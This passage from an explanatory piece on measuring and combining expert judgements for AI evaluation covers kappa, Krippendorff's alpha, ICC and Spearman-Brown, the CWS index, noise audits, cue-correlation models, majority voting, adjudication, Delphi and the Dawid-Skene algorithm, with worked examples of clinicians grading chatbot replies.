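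This makes general cut-offs hard to defend. On a popular scale, a kappa of .81 or more is "almost perfect", one above .61 is "substantial" and one above .41 is "moderate". The raters in the table drop from almost perfect to moderate and then to below "fair" without becoming less accurate. Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity* that the scale comes from behavioural science and has no special authority in AI evaluation. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement. Caban picked the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so the share in the whole field may differ.

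Statisticians have proposed several replacements for kappa. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compared five of them with kappa and found that even for very accurate raters, all of them shift with the mix of cases, though some shift less. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) proposed one of the steadier ones, AC1, which keeps kappa's formula but estimates chance agreement as $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of replies that the two raters call harmful. For the skewed set, chance agreement is then 9.5% instead of 90.5%, and AC1 is .93. For the balanced set, AC1 is .88. By this measure the experts agree better on the skewed set, although they agreed on only two of the eight replies that either of them called harmful. That seems like the wrong result for a safety test, in which the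 harmful replies matter most.

Cicchetti and Feinstein's own, simpler remedy is to report agreement separately for each answer. For "harmful", it is twice the number of replies that both experts call harmful, divided by the total number of "harmful" labels they gave. This gives $4/10 = .40$ in the skewed set and $94/100 = .94$ in the balanced one. For "harmless", the figures are .97 and .94. The .40 shows that the experts in the skewed set can't agree on what is harmful, which neither the raw agreement of 94% nor the kappa of .37 shows alone. At a minimum, evaluators can report raw agreement next to kappa, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does, so that readers can tell inconsistent judging from the effect of a rare answer.

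### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa assumes two raters who both label every case. In its basic form, it also treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha has neither restriction. It works for any number of raters, for ordered scales and for data with gaps, which is why *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI-assisted peer review, uses it for papers that had different numbers of reviewers. The formula is

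$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same case and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two ratings picked at random from the whole set. The evaluator decides what counts as disagreement. With squared differences, for example, a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5.

Alpha has the same problem as kappa with rare answers, and it is also .37 for the skewed set above. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had three people relabel texts from published studies. In four of those studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and the coders' raw agreement was above 85% but alpha was below .45.

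A negative alpha can have two different causes. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how far chatbots had recognised a user's delusion, over 449 days of conversation in total. Four of the chatbots almost never left the lowest stage, and their alphas were negative even though the raters agreed most on these chatbots. With so little variation, $D_e$ is close to zero, and a few stray ratings are enough to make $D_o$ larger than $D_e$. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, by contrast, the alpha for boundaries was negative because the experts used different parts of the scale. Anyone who looks at the raw ratings can tell the two cases apart.

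### One rater or a panel average

For numerical grades, researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Grades vary partly because some replies are better than others and partly because of the raters, who may be strict, lenient or careless. If $V_c$ is the variance that comes from the cases and $V_r$ is the variance that comes from the raters, the ICC for a single rater is

$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{V_c}{V_c + V_r}.$$

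In this version, a clinician who always grades one point lower than a colleague adds to $V_r$, even though the two rank all the replies identically. Counting that difference is right when the grades themselves serve as reference answers. Other versions ignore constant differences in strictness and give higher figures.

If $k$ raters grade every reply and the evaluator takes the average, the variance from the raters shrinks to $V_r/k$, as long as they err independently. Replacing $V_r$ with $V_r/k$ and rearranging gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

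$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \times \text{ICC}_1}{1 + (k-1) \times \text{ICC}_1}.$$

In the diabetic kidney disease study, five clinicians also graded the answers for accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. The ICC for one clinician was .647, so the formula predicts

$$\frac{5 \times .647}{1 + 4 \times .647} = .902$$

for the average of all five, which is the figure that Yu and colleagues report. For empathy, the ICC rises from .552 to .860. The study treats .75 as acceptable. A single clinician misses that mark on both qualities, while the five-clinician average clears it easily. Since the study scored chatbots by the average, .902 is the right figure for its accuracy scores. A developer who copies the method but hires one clinician should expect something closer to .647. These clinicians had also had 90 minutes of training and had discussed 30 practice answers, so untrained graders might do worse.

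The formula also gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability. Reaching an ICC of .90 for empathy would have taken eight clinicians in the study. With the pooled ICC of .27 that three psychiatrists reached in the mental health study, it would take 25 raters to reach .90.

Averaging can therefore make almost any group of experts look reliable, including one with no common standard. Suppose half of all clinicians grade replies purely on accuracy, the other half grade purely on warmth, and the two qualities are unrelated. The grades of two random clinicians then correlate perfectly half the time and not at all the other half, so the ICC is .50 for one rater and .91 for the average of ten. The average is reliable because most panels of ten contain a similar mix of the two groups. But it measures an even blend of accuracy and warmth that none of the clinicians uses or, perhaps,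 would defend. Shanteau's livestock judges, whose ratings correlated at .50, would also reach .91 if ten of them rated each pig.

A panel can also have high overall reliability when one rater scores differently from the rest. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, the ICC for the four-rater average was .948, but one rater's mean score was 2.47, while the others' ranged from 2.09 to 2.21. That rater's kappas with the other three were around .69, while theirs with one another were between .91 and .95. The study used the median of the four ratings, which largely removes the outlier's influence. This is sensible if the outlier was wrong, but if only the outlier applied the scale correctly, the medians are consistently too low.

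Like kappa, the ICC depends on which cases the evaluator includes. Suppose the raters contribute a variance of 0.5 to the scores. If the replies range from very poor to excellent and contribute a variance of 1, the ICC for one rater is 0.67. If the evaluator keeps only middle-quality replies, which contribute a variance of 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.33 even though the raters are the same.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines a related statistic, KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist separate good answers from bad. A model judged 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists, and its verdicts gave a KR-20 of .5223. The correct verdicts gave .5231, so a reader who took KR-20 as a measure of the judge's reliability would have rated this judge almost the same as one that makes no errors. In simulations that held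 the judge's error rate at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from .01 to .68. Zhu recommends reporting the spread of the cases alongside any such coefficient, which would be a good rule for human panels too.

### The CWS index

A low kappa or ICC shows that experts differ, but it doesn't show whose judgement is better. Shanteau and the psychologist David Weiss looked for a way to assess each expert alone. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, argue that a good judge has to treat different cases differently and similar cases similarly. Either is easy to manage without the other. Someone who grades every reply 5 is perfectly consistent, and someone who picks grades out of a hat may spread them widely. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index combines the two as

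$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}}.$$

Suppose a clinician grades three replies twice on a scale from 1 to 10 and gives them (2, 3), (5, 5) and (8, 9). The averages for the three replies are 2.5, 5 and 8.5, and the overall average is 5.33. Discrimination is the sum of the squared distances from the overall average, times the number of ratings per reply, divided by the number of replies minus one:

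$$\frac{2 \times (2.83^2 + 0.33^2 + 3.17^2)}{3 - 1} = 18.17.$$

Inconsistency is the variance within each pair of grades, averaged over the three replies. The pairs have variances of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which average 0.33. The index is $18.17/0.33 = 54.5$. This index is the F-ratio from an analysis of variance. The table compares this clinician with three others.

| Clinician | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
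|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3 | 5, 5 | 8, 9 | 18.17 | 0.33 | 54.5 |
| B | 4, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 6 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| C | 1, 4 | 5, 5 | 7, 10 | 18.17 | 3.00 | 6.1 |
| D | 9, 8 | 5, 5 | 3, 2 | 18.17 | 0.33 | 54.5 |

B repeats grades as closely as A does but gives different replies nearly the same grade. C separates the replies as well as A does but is much less consistent. D ranks the replies in the opposite order from A but also scores 54.5, so at least one of them is badly wrong despite an excellent score.

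The index has no natural cut-off, and it is infinite for anyone who repeats every grade exactly, so it is mainly useful for comparing people who have judged the same cases. An evaluator can collect the data with little extra work by including a few repeated cases in an ordinary labelling job. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes a 1998 study that asked 27 general practitioners to estimate the probability of heart failure in 45 cases, five of which appeared twice. The two estimates were within 10 percentage points of each other 62% of the time, and more than 20 points apart 13% of the time.

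### Does the index track accuracy?

In 2009, Weiss and colleagues tested the CWS index on two tasks with known right answers. In the first, 20 students saw numbers for a few seconds, then added and multiplied them in their heads. Each student did every problem twice. The researchers ranked the students by how far their answers were from the right ones, and again by the CWS index, which is calculated without the right answers. The two rankings correlated at .46, or .50 without one student whose CWS score was far above everyone else's.

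In the second test, 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target from several distances. The index used only how far the ball travelled, not its direction or the target's location. Its ranking of the golfers still correlated at .68 with their ranking by accuracy.

The researchers also tried consensus, which scores people by how close they come to the group's average. It did better than the CWS index on both tasks, with correlations of .70 for arithmetic and .89 for golf. One would expect this when everyone aims at the same target and most errors cancel out. But if most of the experts share a mistake, as in the invented example of the five scans, consensus rewards it, while the CWS index at least doesn't penalise the one expert who disagrees.

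These results are encouraging but imprecise. With 12 golfers, a correlation of .68 is compatible with a true value between roughly .2 and .9, and for the students the range is about zero to .75. Both tasks also have right answers, which validation requires, so the results may not carry over to the tasks where evaluators would need the index.

*Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception* (Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, 2009) reported less encouraging results. Qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rated the danger in various weather scenarios, and the three groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly. The qualified pilots discriminated best between the scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent. The researchers suspected that people were remembering their earlier ratings, so they ran a second study with an added task designed to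 prevent this. This time, pilots with more flight experience had higher CWS scores. However, the second study included only qualified pilots, so it doesn't show that the improved procedure can distinguish pilots from geography students. It also used flight experience as the measure of expertise, and experience is a weak sign of accuracy in many professions. The memory problem also applies to labelling AI outputs, because a clinician who remembers giving a reply a 4 will probably give it a 4 again.

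Mellers and colleagues tested the index's two components, consistency and discrimination, separately on "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% of participants in large forecasting tournaments. They asked people what probability they attached to phrases such as "likely" in statements about world events. Superforecasters gave narrower ranges for what a phrase could mean, which the researchers counted as consistency, and put more distance between "almost impossible" and "almost certain", which they counted as discrimination. Superforecasters were no better than ordinary forecasters or students on a second measure of consistency, how little a phrase's meaning shifted from one event to another. Consistency and discrimination had a correlation of .22 in one survey and .39 in another. Both are worth measuring, because people who are good at one are only slightly more likely to be good at the other.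 None of the tasks had people judge the same case twice, so the results support the idea behind the index more than the index itself.

The index's best-known flaw, which Weiss and Shanteau acknowledged in 2003, is that an expert can score well by attending consistently to something irrelevant. A clinician who graded chatbot replies by their length would separate long replies from short ones, give nearly the same grades a month later, and get a high CWS score. The golfers could also have scored well by hitting every ball exactly the right distance in the wrong direction. A low score is therefore a better reason to drop an expert from a panel than a high score is to trust one. Weiss and colleagues respond that the evaluator must know the field well enough to measure the quality that matters, but that quality is what the clinicians disagree about when they grade a reply to a suicidal user.

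## Why experts disagree, and why they agree

When two clinicians give the same reply different grades, they may have different values, or one of them may have skipped a line. These problems need very different remedies, but agreement statistics don't show which one occurred. Clinicians grading a chatbot's reply to a user who wants to stop taking antidepressants could disagree for at least five reasons.

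| Cause | Example | What would remove the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse | One clinician overlooks the sentence telling the user to reduce the dose slowly. | A second look |
| Missing information | The transcript doesn't give the dose, so each clinician assumes a different one. | Adding the dose |
| Vague question | The form asks whether the reply is "safe". One clinician takes this to mean free of errors, another to mean unlikely to lead to harm. | A definition of "safe" |
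| Different theories of the case | The user felt low after missing some pills. One clinician suspects withdrawal, another a return of the depression. | Evidence about which theory is right |
| Different values | One clinician cares most about the user's right to decide, another about preventing a relapse. | More facts won't help. The developers have to choose a standard or report both grades. |

Evaluators can do a lot about the first three. Vague questions are easy to miss because ordinary words seem clear to the person who wrote them. Mellers and colleagues cite research in which people took a "good chance" of cancer to mean a higher probability than a "good chance" of rain. Some questions have no best answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found benchmark items with duplicate options, and others that asked for the better of two nearly equivalent replies. Even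 highly competent experts will disagree over such replies unless the form allows a tie.

The information that experts lack may not exist yet. *Public perceptions of expert disagreement* (Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes a lack of knowledge, which research can reduce, from randomness in the world, which it can't. Analysts who disagree about whether a war will break out five years from now probably face both.

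Different theories are harder to remove, partly because experience can create them. *Experts learn to disagree* models experts who get feedback only on the options they choose. For example, a doctor whose first few patients do badly on a drug may stop prescribing it and never find out that it helps most people. A colleague whose first patients do well keeps prescribing it. After twenty years of practice, the two disagree more than when they started.

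Asking experts how sure they are is an easy way to narrow down why they disagree. Dieckmann and colleagues mention a study of foodborne illness that separated experts who disagreed but were confident in their own estimates from those who disagreed and were unsure. Unsure experts probably need more information, while confident ones are more likely to hold different theories or values, or to have understood the question differently.

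### Does disagreement disprove expertise?

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued in 1974 that agreement is necessary for expertise. Broomell and Budescu summarise his argument as requiring experts to be consistent, to identify and group the same cues, and to weigh and combine them in similar ways. On this view, experts who contradict one another are incompetent or biased, and some may not be experts at all. But the pathologists in Einhorn's own example weighted what they saw on biopsy slides very differently, which fits poorly with his theory.

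According to Dieckmann and colleagues, Jeryl Mumpower and Thomas Stewart (1996) traced disagreement to the fundamental limits of human judgement. On this view, competent and unbiased experts can think about a complex problem differently, and they may disagree about its causes, the right method of analysis or the meaning of the existing evidence. In *Why Do Experts Disagree?* (2000), Shanteau likewise wrote that disagreement should be expected, because real problems are ill-structured and keep changing.

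Experts sometimes agree more as they gain experience. In Shanteau's 2000 essay, the correlation between different auditors' judgements rose with experience, from .66 to .76 to .83. Auditors work to shared written standards, which may be why their judgements converge while the two doctors' judgements diverge.

Einhorn's condition is much more plausible for a group than for an individual. One accurate expert among mistaken colleagues will disagree with all of them. Even two good experts need not agree much. If each expert's judgements correlate at $v$ with the truth, Broomell and Budescu's analysis implies that the correlation between the two experts must be at least

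$$2v^2 - 1.$$

When $v$ is .9, the minimum is .62. When $v$ is .7, it is −.02, so two fairly accurate experts could be uncorrelated. In a large panel, however, low agreement limits how accurate the members can be on average, so it is good evidence that some members are inaccurate.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, define noise as unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same, and divide it into three kinds. Level noise is the difference between strict and lenient judges. Pattern noise is the variation that remains after level noise, because judges differ in which cases they treat more harshly or mildly than usual. Occasion noise is variation within one person. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

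In the following invented example, two clinicians grade two replies twice on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Accurate but cold reply | Warm but vague reply | Clinician's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 8, 10 | 3, 5 | 6.5 |
| Clinician B | 2, 4 | 5, 7 | 4.5 |
| **Reply's average** | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

A's average is 1 point above the overall average and B's is 1 point below, so level noise, measured as a squared distance, is $1^2 = 1$. Since A is 1 point more generous overall, we would expect A to give the cold reply about $6 + 1 = 7$. A's two grades for it average 9, 2 points higher. The other three pairs of grades are also 2 points from where we would expect them, so pattern noise is $2^2 = 4$. Every grade is 1 point from the clinician's own average for that reply, so occasion noise is 1. The three add up to 6, which is the average squared distance between each of the eight grades and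 the average grade for its reply.

An evaluator can remove the level noise by subtracting a point from A's grades and adding one to B's, and can reduce the occasion noise by having each clinician grade the replies several more times. Neither step affects the pattern noise, which is two thirds of the total. Lapses mostly cause occasion noise, while different values mostly cause pattern noise. A vague question can cause level noise if some people read "safe" more strictly than others, or pattern noise if they look for different dangers. Shanteau's livestock judges, who each had a consistent but different idea of a good pig, are a clear example of pattern noise.

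Kahneman and colleagues describe a noise audit, a study that measures noise, in which 208 American federal judges read the same 16 fictional cases and proposed sentences. All the judges wanted to send the defendant to prison in only 3 of the 16 cases. The average sentence was 7 years, and two judges picked at random differed by 3.8 years on average. The standard deviation of the sentences for a case was about 3.4 years, and level noise and pattern noise contributed about 2.4 years each ($2.4^2 + 2.4^2 \approx 3.4^2$). Each judge saw each case only once, so the figure for pattern noise also includes any occasion noise. Evaluators have to repeat some cases to separate the two.

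In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman recommends noise audits for organisations whose employees do interchangeable work, a description that fits a panel of labellers. He adds that noise is a statistical property of many judgements, so it makes no sense to attribute the error in a particular judgement to it. Developers can therefore use an audit to measure how much their labels vary, but not to identify which labels to correct.

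Calling the variation noise also assumes that nobody wants it. The assumption is reasonable for prison sentences, since a defendant's punishment shouldn't depend on which judge is free that day. It is less clearly reasonable for A and B, who may each be applying a defensible standard of care. Researchers have similarly split the variation in physicians' grades on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, into components, but we can't tell from the numbers alone whether a stable difference between physicians is a fault.

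### How correlated cues produce agreement

Agreement needs an explanation too. In Broomell and Budescu's model, an expert gives each cue a weight, adds up the weighted cues and makes some random error. The correlation between two experts then depends on five things:

- how strongly the cues correlate with one another
- how many cues there are
- how unequally each expert weights them
- how similar the two experts' weights are
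- how much random error the experts make

If the two experts are equally error-prone and equally selective, the correlation between them is

$$r = \frac{c + (1-c)S}{c + (1-c)H} \times \frac{1}{1+\delta}.$$

Here $c$ is the correlation between any two cues, and $\delta$ is the variance of an expert's random error divided by the variance of that expert's error-free judgements. $S$ is the sum, over all cues, of the product of the two experts' weights, and $H$ is the sum of one expert's squared weights. The number of cues and the pattern of weights affect the result only through $S$ and $H$.

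Suppose the cues are a reply's accuracy and its warmth. One clinician bases 80% of the grade on accuracy and 20% on warmth, and a colleague does the reverse. Then $S = 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$ and $H = 0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The table shows the two clinicians' correlation when $\delta$ is 0.1, along with that of two other pairs.

| Correlation between accuracy and warmth | Both weight accuracy 80% | Opposite weights (80/20 and 20/80) | One uses only accuracy, the other only warmth |
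|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .91 | .43 | 0 |
| .5 | .91 | .71 | .45 |
| .8 | .91 | .84 | .73 |

In the bottom right cell, the two clinicians share no grading criteria, yet their grades correlate at .73 because most of the accurate replies in the test set also happen to be warm. If the developers later test a chatbot that is accurate but cold, the agreement will disappear. The developers could find this out earlier by including some replies that are accurate but cold, or warm but inaccurate.

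Broomell and Budescu found that, in most realistic situations, the correlation between cues affects agreement more than the similarity of the experts' weights does. The difference grows with the number of cues. They concluded, contrary to Einhorn, that experts usually don't need to weigh cues alike in order to agree.

They tested the model on 16 fantasy-baseball enthusiasts, who estimated the value of professional players from four or five statistics, with the names hidden. The experts' estimates correlated at .61 on average in the group whose statistics were least correlated (.27), and at .88 in the group whose statistics were most correlated (.74). The other two groups broke this pattern, because the estimates correlated at .77 when the statistics correlated at .49, but only at .66 when the statistics correlated at .61. The full model put all four groups in the right order and was never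 off by more than .08. However, the researchers had estimated the experts' weights and errors from the same judgements, so this tested how well the model fits more than how well it predicts.

### Agreement without accuracy

Accuracy explained only part of the agreement among experts in the situations Broomell and Budescu modelled. Experts who are all close to the truth must agree to some extent, so Broomell and Budescu calculated the least agreement that a given level of accuracy requires. The agreement among the model's experts was always at least halfway from that minimum to perfect agreement.

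The formula for $r$ has no term for the right answer, so experts will agree just as much if their cues have nothing to do with it. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer, who can reason consistently without any link to reality. Astrologers who learned from the same handbook and looked at the same star chart would also agree. Doctors have far better cues, but they too share textbooks, teachers and test results. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of .76 to .79 in medicine and .82 to .96 in economic modelling. Economists work from much the same published data, so their high correlations alone are little reason to trust their forecasts.

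Answer keys can share mistakes in the same way. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found that errors in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, reappeared in later benchmarks built from these two, sometimes in many variants. Someone who found the same wrong answer in three benchmarks might think it had been confirmed three times. People seem prone to this mistake. In four experiments, participants were as confident in a conclusion when every report of it relied on one primary source as when the reports had independent sources, even right after saying that independent sources were more believable.

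Joint training can clarify a vague question, but it can also pass on the trainer's preferences, as with the trainee underwriters. High agreement after a training session therefore shows mainly that the graders learned the scale.

### Consensus as a test of expertise

Weiss and Shanteau argued in 2003 that agreement with other experts is neither necessary nor sufficient for expertise. As with the five scans, the most accurate judge can be the one who disagrees with the rest, and a shortcut shared by the others is enough to cause this. Suppose a group of people have a few seconds to multiply 48 by 67. All but one round the numbers to 50 and 70 and answer 3,500. The one who works out the correct answer, 3,216, is the furthest from the consensus.

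Their alternative was the CWS index, which gives higher scores to people who judge different cases differently and repeated cases alike. Broomell and Budescu agree that consistency is critical but think the index's measure of discrimination may be too narrow. When a case has many related cues, different combinations of them can lead to the same right answer. An expert who gives two very different-looking patients the same diagnosis may be correct, but the index would count this as poor discrimination.

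The best evidence for consensus comes from the mental arithmetic and golf experiments, where consensus tracked accuracy better than the index did. Neither averaging nor a majority vote removes a mistake that most of a group shares, but Weiss and colleagues concluded that consensus can stand in for correct answers when people do the task reasonably well.

Consensus would be most useful where the correct answers are unknown, but that is also where it is hardest to check whether the experts do the task well. One option is to give the same panel some similar cases with known outcomes. Another is to examine why the experts agree. *When is Consensus Knowledge Based?* proposes that a consensus is more likely to rest on knowledge if its members share standards of evidence, if several different lines of evidence seem to support the same conclusion, and if the members are socially diverse. Five radiologists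 from one hospital who look at the same X-ray may share standards of evidence without meeting the other two conditions. Their agreement would be more convincing if radiologists trained elsewhere reached the same diagnosis and a laboratory test supported it.

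## Combining several expert judgements, or keeping them apart

Most scoring software requires one reference answer per case, so an evaluator with labels from five experts must usually combine them. The methods range from counting votes to statistical models that estimate how reliable each expert is. All of them work well as long as the experts don't make the same mistakes.

### Majority vote

Suppose five experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

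$$10 \times 0.7^3 \times 0.3^2 + 5 \times 0.7^4 \times 0.3 + 0.7^5 = 0.84.$$

The panel is therefore more accurate than any of its members. But if each expert is right only 45% of the time, the same calculation gives 41% accuracy for the panel, and adding experts makes the labels less accurate.

| Each expert's accuracy | 1 expert | 5 experts | 25 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, independent errors | 70% | 84% | 98% |
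| 45%, independent errors | 45% | 41% | 31% |
| 70%, shared errors | 70% | 78% | 80% |

In the last row, one case in five is misleading, perhaps because a tumour looks like harmless tissue. Each expert is right on 85% of the ordinary cases but only 10% of the misleading ones, so the average is still 70%. A panel of five now gets 78% right, and no panel of these experts, of any size, can do better than 80%, because the majority is almost always wrong on the misleading cases. Shared training has the same effect as misleading cases.

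Evaluators sometimes use the majority's share of the vote as a measure of confidence, so that a 4–1 vote counts as 80%. That is too cautious if the experts are independent. If five such experts are each right 70% of the time, and positive and negative cases are equally common, a 4–1 majority is right 93% of the time. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, found that majorities in 39 real data sets labelled by crowds were, on average, right more often than their vote shares implied.

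A majority label can also change if the same experts vote again. *Repeatability of radiographic assessments for feline hip dysplasia* compared the consensus scores that X-rays of cats' hips received in two assessments. The score changed up to 30% of the time, depending on the first score and on how the researchers defined consensus.

### Adjudication

Adjudication focuses experts' effort on the cases where they disagree. *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, a test of three chatbots on 100 cases, is a typical example. Two consultants independently graded the chatbots' answers on a six-point scale. They discussed an answer if their grades were at least two points apart, or if they disagreed about whether the diagnosis was right or the content unsafe. If they still couldn't agree, a third consultant decided.

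For yes-or-no labels, having a third expert independently judge only the cases where the first two disagree gives the same labels as a majority vote of three, because the third vote can't change the result when the first two agree. Adjudication is cheaper because the third expert reads fewer cases. If all three experts are right 90% of the time and err independently, both methods give labels that are 97% accurate, but the first two experts agree on 82% of cases, so an adjudicator has to read only the other 18%.

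The weakness is that nobody rechecks the cases on which the first two experts agree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of cases, but the figure could be far higher if they trained together. An evaluator can check this by also sending the third expert a random sample of the agreed cases. Hiding the first two answers helps keep the third expert's judgement independent.

Some projects have experts discuss their disagreements before voting. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis*, a test of ChatGPT-5 on dental X-rays, three radiologists read every image independently, discussed the ones they disagreed on, and took a two-to-one vote if discussion failed. The paper describes reliability testing as not applicable because the reference standard was a consensus. That seems wrong, since agreement could have been calculated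 from the three independent readings. Without that figure, we can't tell whether discussion settled a small or large share of the images.

Discussion can improve a label if one radiologist points out a shadow that the others missed. It can also produce agreement because a junior colleague gives in to a senior one, and the final label looks just as unanimous.

### Delphi

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to let experts learn from one another without that social pressure. It has four steps:

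1. Each expert answers privately, and the experts remain anonymous to one another.
2. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, such as the median and the range of the middle half. In the classic version, experts whose answers fall outside that range also give their reasons.
3. The experts answer again, privately, and can change their minds without losing face.
4. When the answers stop changing much, usually after two or three rounds, the facilitator takes the mean or median.

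Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, reviewed studies that compared Delphi with a plain average of independent judgements. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was also more accurate than ordinary group meetings in five studies and less accurate in one. The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest, because seven of the 12 favourable studies gave only qualified support, and many Delphi experiments used students answering almanac questions. In a 1971 study, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own field and less accurate on questions from outside it, which suggests that the choice of questions matters.

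Anonymity doesn't remove the pressure to conform, since people can also defer to an average. In a 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright, some participants saw only the group's average between rounds, some saw only other people's reasons, and some saw nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes tended to make the forecasts more accurate. The other two groups made larger changes that did not tend to improve accuracy. Rowe and Wright therefore recommend sending reasons along with the average. They also advise against adding rounds to force a consensus when experts have good grounds for disagreeing.

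Face-to-face discussion can work too, if the experts answer privately before and after it. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, ran six workshops in which life scientists estimated facts from their fields, saw one another's estimates, discussed them and then estimated again. In all six, the individual estimates became more accurate on average. But these questions had factual answers, so someone in the room might have known a relevant fact. There is less reason to expect an improvement when experts discuss how warm a chatbot's reply should be.

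Whichever form of discussion evaluators use, they should keep the experts' first, independent labels, because agreement measured afterwards mostly shows how persuasive the discussion was.

### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Voting gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each expert's error rates even when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene were addressing errors in patients' records.

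The algorithm estimates both the right answers and how often each expert makes mistakes. It starts with a guess at the answers and estimates each expert's error rate by comparing their labels with that guess. It then uses the error rates to work out the most probable answers, and repeats both steps with the improved answers.

In the following invented example, three clinicians label 200 chatbot replies as harmful or harmless. In each row, the majority label is "harmful" for half of the replies and "harmless" for the other half.

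| Pattern of labels | Replies |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 94 |
| A disagrees with B and C | 22 |
| B disagrees with A and C | 42 |
| C disagrees with A and B | 42 |

**Step 1.** Start with the majority label for each reply.

**Step 2.** We treat these labels as correct and count how often each clinician matches them, separately for harmful and harmless replies. A matches 178 of the 200 labels (89%), and B and C each match 158 (79%). In this example, the rates are the same for both kinds of reply. We also calculate the share of replies that are harmful, $\pi$, which is one half.

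**Step 3.** Use the error rates to calculate how likely each reply is to be harmful:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{\pi \, h_A h_B h_C}{\pi \, h_A h_B h_C + (1-\pi) \, g_A g_B g_C}.$$

Here $h_A$ is the probability that A would give the label A actually gave if the reply were harmful, and $g_A$ is the same probability if the reply were harmless. When only A says "harmful", the result is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.89 \times 0.21 \times 0.21}{0.5 \times 0.89 \times 0.21 \times 0.21 + 0.5 \times 0.11 \times 0.79 \times 0.79} = 0.36.$$

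**Step 4.** Go back to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the majority labels. A reply with a probability of 0.36 now counts as 0.36 of a harmful reply and 0.64 of a harmless one. Continue until the numbers stop changing.

| Round | A's accuracy | B's and C's accuracy | Chance that A is right against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | 79.0% | 36% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 74.6% | 46% |
| 3 | 88.3% | 73.2% | 50% |
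| Final | 95.0% | 70.0% | 78% |

B and C agree with each other less often than either agrees with A, and the simplest explanation is that A is the best of the three. By the end, the algorithm gives every reply A's label, even where B and C both disagree with A. If the algorithm's assumptions hold, these labels are right on 95% of the replies, compared with 89% for the majority vote. As the example suggests, the algorithm can take many rounds to settle, and Dawid and Skene called it "slow but sure".

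Estimating separate error rates for each answer is useful when experts lean in different directions. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) fitted a version of the model to five dentists' readings of more than 3,600 dental X-rays. The model estimated that four of the dentists were very good at recognising healthy teeth but missed a good deal of decay, while the fifth did better on decayed teeth than on healthy ones. On 789 teeth, only the fifth dentist reported decay. A majority vote labels all of these teeth healthy and takes no account of which dentist disagreed.

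The algorithm's advantage over a majority vote depends on the labellers. In simulations for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), it recovered the correct label for about 3 percentage points more items when the labellers were a mixture of experts and mediocre workers. The advantage grew to between 9 and 11 points when the labellers' error rates also depended on the right answer and two of the twelve labellers were worse than chance.

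#### What the algorithm takes for granted

The model assumes that each case has one true answer and that, given that answer, the experts' errors are independent. Both assumptions can be badly wrong for the labels that AI evaluators use.

If two experts always give the same answer, the algorithm can only account for this by estimating that both are always right, but they may have learned the same mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI judges, two of which share training data and prompts. A method that assumes the judges make errors independently chooses the wrong label, even when it has each judge's exact error rates, because it counts the two similar judges as separate evidence.

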